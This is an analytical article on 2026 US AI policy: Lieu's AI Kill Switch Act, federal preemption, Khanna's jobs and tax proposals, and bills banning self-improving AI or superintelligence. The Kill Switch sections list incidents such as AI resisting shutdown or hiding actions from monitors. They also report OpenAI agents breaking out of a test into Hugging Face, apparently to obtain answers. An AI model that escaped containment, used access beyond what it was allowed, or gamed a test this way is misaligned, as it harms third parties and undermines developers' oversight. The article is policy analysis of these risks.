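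The bill covers a company only if it operates a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

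The revenue test is ambiguous because it counts revenue from "such technology", which could mean all of a company's large AI systems or only one. On the narrower reading, a new model would not be covered until the year after it earned $500 million, and by then the company might have replaced it. On either reading, the law would not cover a well-funded laboratory that kept its best model for internal use and sold very little. The department could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

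A covered company would need the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. A company that runs a model on its own servers already has most of this ability, because it can turn the servers off. The larger changes are the reporting duty and the government's power to give orders.

A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Covered incidents include unintended behavior by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Other incidents count even if they cause no damage, such as interference with a shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

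Once the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that an incident has occurred, he or she may order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company may also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

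Penalties run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue test could lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. The threat would be much smaller for the largest companies.

These provisions give a political appointee a lot of discretion. AI agents often do small things their developers did not intend, and a hostile administration could call one of these actions a loss of control. The proportionality requirement and the right to go to court limit that danger, but a company could lose many customers before a court ruled. On the other hand, a department that had to wait for ten deaths would often act too late. The bill would be easier to defend if it set a minimum severity for incidents that cause no damage.

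The bill would also keep much of what the department learned confidential. Nonpublic information that companies submitted would be exempt from federal and state open-records laws, and it requires a report to Congress only when the Secretary issues an order.

Several AI safety groups endorsed the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compared reliable controls to a car's brakes, arguing that they would help companies sell AI for riskier uses. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, includes his endorsement and a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Those voters may not support letting Homeland Security decide when companies must use it.

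### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in

In the same release, Lieu's office wrote that the bill "addresses the problems" caused by two recent events, but the bill fits neither event well. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the other, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in one of OpenAI's own tests. SB 53 has a similar exclusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out this gap and added that OpenAI had not released the model. The model's unreleased status is less of an obstacle to applying the bill. The bill applies only to companies that offer covered technology to others, but it defines that technology only by the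 cost of computing power, so the definition may well include unreleased models.

The testing exclusion is the harder problem. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment". OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the test, and that the phrase "other structured testing" has no such limit.

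Even if the department won that argument, it would still have to show that the break-in was a covered incident. Nobody has reported damage near $100 million, so the department would probably call it a loss of control. But OpenAI had told the agents to find and exploit security flaws, and they apparently broke in to get the answers, which means OpenAI had set the goal even though it did not intend the method. Lieu himself wrote in an op-ed that the model "was just trying to finish its homework".

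The dates help explain the mismatch. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, and the break-in became their best argument for it.

One lesson Lieu drew in the op-ed was that a test environment built to contain a model had failed, which is a good reason to change the exclusion. But testers deliberately provoke bad behavior, and a company that had to report every instance might test less, so the bill could exempt behavior that stays inside the test environment and cover anything that gets out.

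Another limit is that the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident, and a model's ability to hack is not an incident. If a company released a model with dangerous abilities and nothing had yet gone wrong, the government would have to look for another law, as it did in the Anthropic case.

### Open-weight models and Lofgren's objection

Lofgren objected to the shutdown duty in SB 1047 on the grounds that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it did not let an official order a shutdown directly. The California attorney general would have had to go to court. Lieu's bill goes further by letting Homeland Security order a shutdown, so a startup could lose a model even if the developer objected.

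The drafters tried to limit disruption. The department would have to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company under an order would have to notify its users where practicable.

Lieu's federal bill is narrower than SB 1047 in other respects. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, with duties that began before training. Lieu's bill contains no general duty of care and does not require safety tests before release. Even a developer with a very dangerous model would comply if it kept a working off switch, reported incidents and obeyed orders.

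The bill refers to open-weight models only once, in requiring Homeland Security to consider how companies make model weights available when it updates the definitions. A company that only posted a model for others to download would probably fall outside the bill, because it would not be running a hosted service and might earn little from the model. A company that also ran a hosted service could be covered, and the department would then have to decide what "shut down" means for copies on other people's computers. SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to models in the developer's possession, but Lieu's bill has no such limit.

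Lieu seems to have had closed-weight models in mind. Companies keep these on their own servers, where an off switch works best. In an August interview, he called for passing the bill that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already breaking into other companies' systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

By late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government on November 9 that Congress could pass it in the weeks between the election and the new term. Otherwise it will expire in early January and he will have to reintroduce it. By then he will be caucus chair and have a say in the party's agenda, though committee chairs will still control most of the drafting. Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said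 about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, described AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

### Preemption and the FRONTIER Act

Lieu does not object to preemption in principle. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025), he said in December 2025 that different rules in every state were "not ideal", but that Congress could not replace them "with nothing" and he wanted a "reasonable standard" first. When Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws later that month, Lieu's office said that only Congress could create a national framework that preempts those laws.

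By November 2026 he was more specific, telling Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling. Yet in the same interview he asked whether industry would rather have rules from the federal government or from 50 states. A federal floor does not give companies that choice, because states can still add requirements. It might reduce the number of state laws, since legislatures have less reason to act when federal rules are strong, but companies that want one set of rules for the whole country would still prefer a ceiling.

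The main bill on the other side of this question is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan developed from their June draft. The bill dropped the three-year suspension, but as introduced it would still bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. California could not, for example, add the yearly audits from SB 1047 to SB 53.

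On November 19, the day after House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair, Trahan published a summary of a revised version. It would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal law and preempt weaker ones, "to create a federal floor". That brings her close to Lieu's position, but she had not published the bill's text by the end of the month. The wording will matter because a state might give developers less time to report an incident than the federal law does, but require reports on fewer kinds of incident. Unless the bill says how to compare such laws and who decides, the courts will have to determine which is more protective.

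Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu is also drafting his own bill, which would set minimum federal standards for testing, audits and disclosure. It could cover much of what the Kill Switch Act leaves out, since audits and tests can find problems before an incident.

The argument over preemption does not follow party lines neatly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah lawmaker, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate offered competing views at a Broadband Breakfast conference where Lieu was due to speak on December 1. Lieu's harder task will be in the Senate, where most bills will still need some Republican votes. Republicans who want a single national standard could ask for a ceiling in return.

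## Khanna's progressive capitalism: sharing the gains from AI and protecting jobs

While Lieu's shutdown bill deals with AI systems that escape human control, Ro Khanna has focused more on what happens if AI works as intended and most of the money goes to its owners. Under his progressive capitalism, private companies would keep building AI for profit, and the government would tax the gains, hire people directly and regulate how employers use the technology.

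### What progressive capitalism means

An early version of the idea appears in Khanna's 2022 book *Dignity in a Digital Age*, which his publisher reissued in paperback as *Progressive Capitalism*. The book is largely a case for spreading technology jobs beyond places like his district, so that people in struggling towns can find good work without moving away.

By 2026 Khanna had widened it into a full economic program. His *Washington Post* op-ed *Progressive capitalism for the post-Trump era* (Khanna, 2026) started from "good jobs", which pay decently, are safe, and give workers a voice in the company and a share of its equity and profits. Under his plan, a federal bank would invest in manufacturing, and new trade schools would train 100,000 workers a year. He defended national health insurance partly as good for the market, because people could start a business or change jobs without losing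 coverage.

Khanna often appears with Bernie Sanders, but their plans for AI companies differ. Under Sanders's plan, the government would acquire 50 percent stakes in companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue through a one-time tax paid in stock, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*. The resulting fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and pay every American a little over $1,000 a year. Khanna would tax the companies without taking shares or board seats.

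He would also rather spend the money on work than on checks. In the June interview *Catching Up With Ro Khanna*, Krugman (2026) asked him about universal basic income, which some technology executives favor. Khanna replied that a plan from OpenAI's Sam Altman would give each American only about $1,000 a year. Sanders's fund would pay roughly the same amount. Khanna is not entirely consistent, since he too has proposed an annual "data dividend" for every American, without naming an amount.

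Growth-first liberals want government to remove obstacles to building. Khanna also wants more factories and much more clean energy, but he doubts that growth alone will help most people. He told Krugman that the country already produces enough wealth for most Americans to have economic security, so it does not have to choose between growth and fairness.

### The argument from globalization

Khanna expects AI to make the country richer. In a Fox News op-ed adapted from a speech at Stanford on February 20, Khanna (2026) wrote that AI could help cure cancer, lower housing costs and make it easier to start a business. But he thinks that without government action, the owners of AI companies will take most of the gains while many workers lose income or jobs. He believes something similar happened under globalization, when factory towns lost their main employers and Congress never created the jobs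 program he thinks they needed.

Common Dreams (2026) reported that wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of the income the American economy generated in the third quarter of 2026, which fits Khanna's fear. The full-year figure is likely to be below half too, which has not happened since 1929. But workers' share was declining long before generative AI, so the figure doesn't show how much AI has contributed.

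The comparison with globalization is also imperfect because imports did the most damage in places that depended on a few industries, whereas AI can affect office workers almost anywhere. Khanna told Krugman that students at Brown and Yale now worry about finding work, so a jobs program could attract a much broader coalition than it did when mainly factory workers needed one. Krugman called this "an indictment of our politics".

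Khanna also argues that government can steer how companies use AI without stopping its development. He relies on the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that companies pay almost no tax on digital tools, while employers and employees together pay around 30 percent when a company hires someone. Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax and $130 after it, and software that does the same job costs $115. The company saves $15 by buying the software, even though the worker costs less before tax. Taxing the two equally would remove that incentive and still allow companies to automate where software is cheaper before tax.

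Khanna says his program is meant "not to slow innovation". But he told Krugman that a tax on AI use would "disincentivize automation", so he wants companies to adopt some kinds of AI more slowly. These aims are compatible if the tax discourages replacing workers without affecting research. However, AI companies fund research partly from sales, so a tax that reduced sales would leave them less to invest. Greg Casar, who proposes a similar tax, openly accepts that it would slow adoption.

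### Seven principles and a jobs program

The Stanford speech set out seven principles for AI. Companies would have to keep people supervising certain work or making the decisions. Large employers would have to bargain with their workers over automation. The tax code would stop favoring machines, and a federal program would create jobs. Data centers would have to benefit the places around them. Social media companies would lose legal protection for violent content that their algorithms amplify. A federal agency would regulate advanced AI much as others regulate nuclear energy and aviation.

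Khanna's main example of keeping humans in the loop is the country's 3.5 million truck drivers. He accepts that self-driving trucks improve safety and efficiency, but wants a driver to stay on board, as pilots do on planes that largely fly themselves. The analogy is weak, because airlines keep pilots to handle emergencies, not to preserve pilots' jobs. If a truck is safer without a person driving, the rule mainly protects drivers' incomes and makes freight more expensive. He has a better case in medicine and law, where someone has to be accountable for a judgment that may be wrong.

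The bargaining proposal would cost the government little because companies would pay for it. Unions or elected representatives would negotiate new roles for displaced workers and could ask for higher wages, profit sharing or a shorter work week. This would let people who know a workplace decide how to share the gains, but it would not help graduates the company never hires.

Khanna's proposal for them is Work for America, a federal jobs program modeled, like Casar's, on the Works Progress Administration. Participants might teach, care for children or elderly people, open a park, or improve government services. Khanna likes the idea of a young person from Fremont, in his district, going to work in Middletown, Ohio. He put the cost at about $50 billion a year.

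The $50 billion is not enough for the program Khanna describes. In a speech on "New Economic Patriotism", published by his office, he promised the chance of such work to "every young person, out of high school or college". A full-time job at the $25 minimum wage he supports pays $52,000 a year, so $50 billion would cover fewer than a million jobs, before payroll taxes, supervisors and materials. About four million Americans turn 18 every year. The program would have to turn many people away, pay less or cost several times as much.

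Economists on the left raised a related objection to a federal jobs bill Khanna wrote in 2018, which offered a full job guarantee only in selected cities and capped jobs elsewhere at 18 months. Stephanie Kelton argued in The Intercept (2018) that a right to work cannot begin as a pilot program and "shouldn't depend on your ZIP code". Work for America would drop the geographic limit but still favor people starting out, so a 50-year-old who lost a job to AI might get less from it than a new graduate.

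Khanna would pay for the program with a tax on tokens. He told Krugman the tax would be easy to collect because companies already pay for tokens. In his February op-ed, however, the tax applied only to business use of AI "that displaces labor", which is much harder to identify. A bank might use the same model to replace call-center staff and to help its remaining employees detect fraud, and the token count wouldn't distinguish between the two uses.

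A tax on every token would avoid that problem but also penalize uses that help workers. Companies could escape it by running open-weight models on their own computers, where nobody bills them for tokens. Casar's plan to tax computing power as well would make that harder. The more either version discouraged automation, the less money it would raise, just when more people needed the jobs program.

### Taxing billionaires

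The largest source of funding for Khanna's plans would be a 5 percent annual tax on billionaires' wealth, which he has proposed with Sanders and says would raise $4.4 trillion over ten years. He would also raise the effective corporate tax rate to at least 28 percent and tax investment gains like wages. These taxes would fund his wider program, including child care at $10 a day and free public college.

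Free-market critics object that such taxes punish success and discourage innovation. Khanna answered in his *Washington Post* op-ed that having $19 billion instead of $20 billion "is not a punishment", and that Tim Cook of Apple and Jensen Huang of Nvidia would not start sleeping in. He is probably right about how hard they would work, but the tax would apply every year. A fortune earning 7 percent would grow slowly after the tax, while one earning 3 percent would shrink. Founders whose wealth is mostly in their own companies might have to sell shares each year, which would gradually weaken their control. Many progressives would welcome that loss of control, but it might matter more to investors than how hard founders work.

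Critics also warn that billionaires will leave. When Krugman raised this about a proposed one-time 5 percent tax on California billionaires, Khanna replied that 85 percent of American venture capital had gone to California in the first quarter of 2026, months after campaigners announced the proposal. He added that billionaires supplied only about 2.5 percent of the state's general fund, so losing a few would do little damage. The venture capital figure shows investors still wanted to fund California companies, although a few huge AI deals can dominate a quarter. It doesn't show where the companies' owners will live. A federal tax would be harder to escape by moving, but opponents would certainly challenge it as unconstitutional.

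A third objection is that taxing AI would help China overtake the United States. Khanna told Krugman that the Chinese government also had reasons to be cautious, because Chinese courts had begun to restrict layoffs caused by AI and youth unemployment was almost 18 percent. He also argued that safe, private AI would sell better abroad. Neither reply fully addresses the token tax, which could make American models more expensive than Chinese ones that companies can download and run themselves.

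### Data centers with conditions

Khanna opposes a national moratorium on new data centers. "We are going to need data centers," he said in Angelo (2026), *Ro Khanna blames ‘clueless’ boomers for Gen Z booing AI*. He expects AI to bring large benefits, and his plan to fund jobs by taxing AI use depends on the industry continuing to operate.

In February Khanna wanted data center developers to pay their full electricity costs, use renewable energy and cooling systems that need little water, and provide computing power to local schools and libraries. On August 6 he introduced a resolution with stricter terms, according to his office's *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026). It calls for banning data centers within 2,500 feet of homes, schools and hospitals, and for letting communities reject any project. Developers would have to publish an independent impact report before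 approval, and households' electricity rates could not rise.

These terms would stop many projects. A single house would rule out data centers on about 450 acres around it, so developers would have to build in remote places, often far from power lines. The resolution also affirms that states may pause all new data centers until they protect residents' bills and water supplies. Khanna has therefore moved closer to the moratorium's supporters, though a resolution of this kind expresses a position and does not bind developers.

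Supporters of a national moratorium think conditions on individual projects are not enough. They want a pause until Congress requires government review of AI systems before release, acts to prevent job losses and ensures that the public shares in the gains, according to Gizmodo. Khanna wants nearly all of this too, but without a nationwide pause in the meantime. The left objects that companies will have less reason to accept such laws once they have built what they need. Khanna would give up that bargaining power to avoid halting construction everywhere while Congress argues, possibly for years.

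### AI and young workers

Much of Khanna's case depends on whether AI is already taking jobs. In a February television interview, he said a Stanford study showed that, for jobs exposed to AI, young people have "16% less of a chance of getting these jobs", according to Grabien's *Rep. Khanna Calls for AI ‘Federal Jobs Program’*.

The figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for many American employers. The paper compares employment in occupations where AI can do more of the work with employment in less exposed ones, adjusting for events that affect a whole company, such as a general hiring freeze. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to the others, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The declines came mainly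 in occupations where AI automates tasks, and much less in those where it helps people do them.

Khanna misstated the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many young people had jobs in these occupations, not an applicant's chance of being hired. That chance also depends on how many people apply and how many employees leave, so it could have fallen by more or less than 16 percent. The decline was also relative to young people's employment in less exposed occupations. If that had grown by 10 percent, a 16 percent relative decline would mean that their employment in the exposed occupations fell by only about 8 percent.

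He was more careful in June, when he told Krugman that AI was "one of the variables" and that technology executives blamed their layoffs on overhiring during the pandemic. Others have pointed to higher interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argued in a February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level workers in exposed occupations fared so much worse.

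The gap has since widened. With data through June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. They still found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

Other researchers have found less evidence of an effect on jobs. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to examine unemployment in June, July and August 2026. The rate for recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young workers without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added almost two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

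Both results can be true, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a restaurant is missing from the software payroll but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's method would miss that kind of harm, and a household survey may include too few recent graduates to detect a modest change. But their findings count against the idea that large numbers of graduates are out of work because of AI.

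French data also suggest a change in hiring more than a fall in total employment. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had declined more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment at companies that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other companies.

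Remote work may explain part of the pattern, because many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that some researchers find much weaker effects once they account for remote work, and it calls the extent of AI's effect on junior workers unresolved. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2025 result held up when they excluded jobs that people could do remotely, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

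AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start careers in exposed occupations, which is a reasonable argument for a program like Work for America. The evidence gives much less support to Khanna's warnings of mass displacement, and none of these studies shows that truck drivers are losing work to AI. Future systems may do more damage, but an argument based on that possibility would rest on a forecast.

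### The Human Control Over AI Act

In September 2026 Khanna warned of a "civilizational extinction risk" and gave CNBC a summary of the Human Control Over AI Act, which he planned to introduce. The bill would ban AI models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls without human direction. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*.

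The agency would license the training and release of frontier models and place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory. It would set standards for kill switches, which Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would also require. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Employees who disabled safeguards, or knowingly deployed an unauthorized system, would face criminal penalties. Khanna said he had drawn on conversations with AI safety nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Like Lieu, Khanna will probably have to bring his bill to the new Congress in January.

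Five days before Khanna's announcement, Sanders and Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes further. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would permanently ban such systems, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would also pause work on any model trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set rules. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53.

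Sanders and Casar would prohibit AI above a certain level of ability, however developers built it, while Khanna would prohibit a method of building AI until regulators approved it. Under his bill, a licensed company could in principle develop a system more capable than any human if people directed the work. In practice the difference could be smaller, depending on whether companies could keep training other models before the new agency began issuing licenses.

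Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits their bill would ban. Khanna's bill could run into a similar problem. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for new models, which is self-improvement in a loose sense. A ban on all of this would disrupt ordinary work at every large laboratory, but if the ban covered only AI acting entirely on its own, developers might easily avoid it by having an employee approve each step.

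The bill is hard to reconcile with Khanna's opposition in 2024 to SB 1047, which he expected to be ineffective and to punish small businesses. SB 1047 did not require licenses, insurance or auditors stationed inside companies. If SB 1047 threatened small businesses that depend on open-weight models, his bill threatens them more, since few insurers would want to cover a model that anyone could download and alter.

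Khanna says such rules belong at the federal level, but that explains only why he preferred Congress to a state legislature. A duty that would be ineffective or punishing in a state law would be no less so in a federal one. A better explanation would be that AI has become more dangerous since 2024 and he now takes the risk more seriously, but he has said he does not regret opposing SB 1047.

### The December hearing

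In early December Khanna raised his concerns about both jobs and safety at a shadow hearing, an unofficial session that the minority party can hold without the majority's consent. He called for a treaty with China that would include mandatory kill switches, audits and a global pause on recursive self-improvement, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). He also wanted a global pause on artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that exceeds human capabilities. This position is closer to Sanders and Casar's than his September bill was, although he was describing an agreement that would also bind China.

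Khanna also said that losing the AI race to China would be a "nightmare", because the United States could not regulate and tax AI if Chinese models became the default. But his own proposals for a token tax and a ban on AI self-improvement could slow American companies while Chinese ones continued, unless Beijing accepted similar limits. He conceded that a comprehensive treaty would not come soon with Trump in the White House, but still urged Congress to act, saying that AI would destroy jobs and worsen inequality unless Congress "regulates and taxes it".
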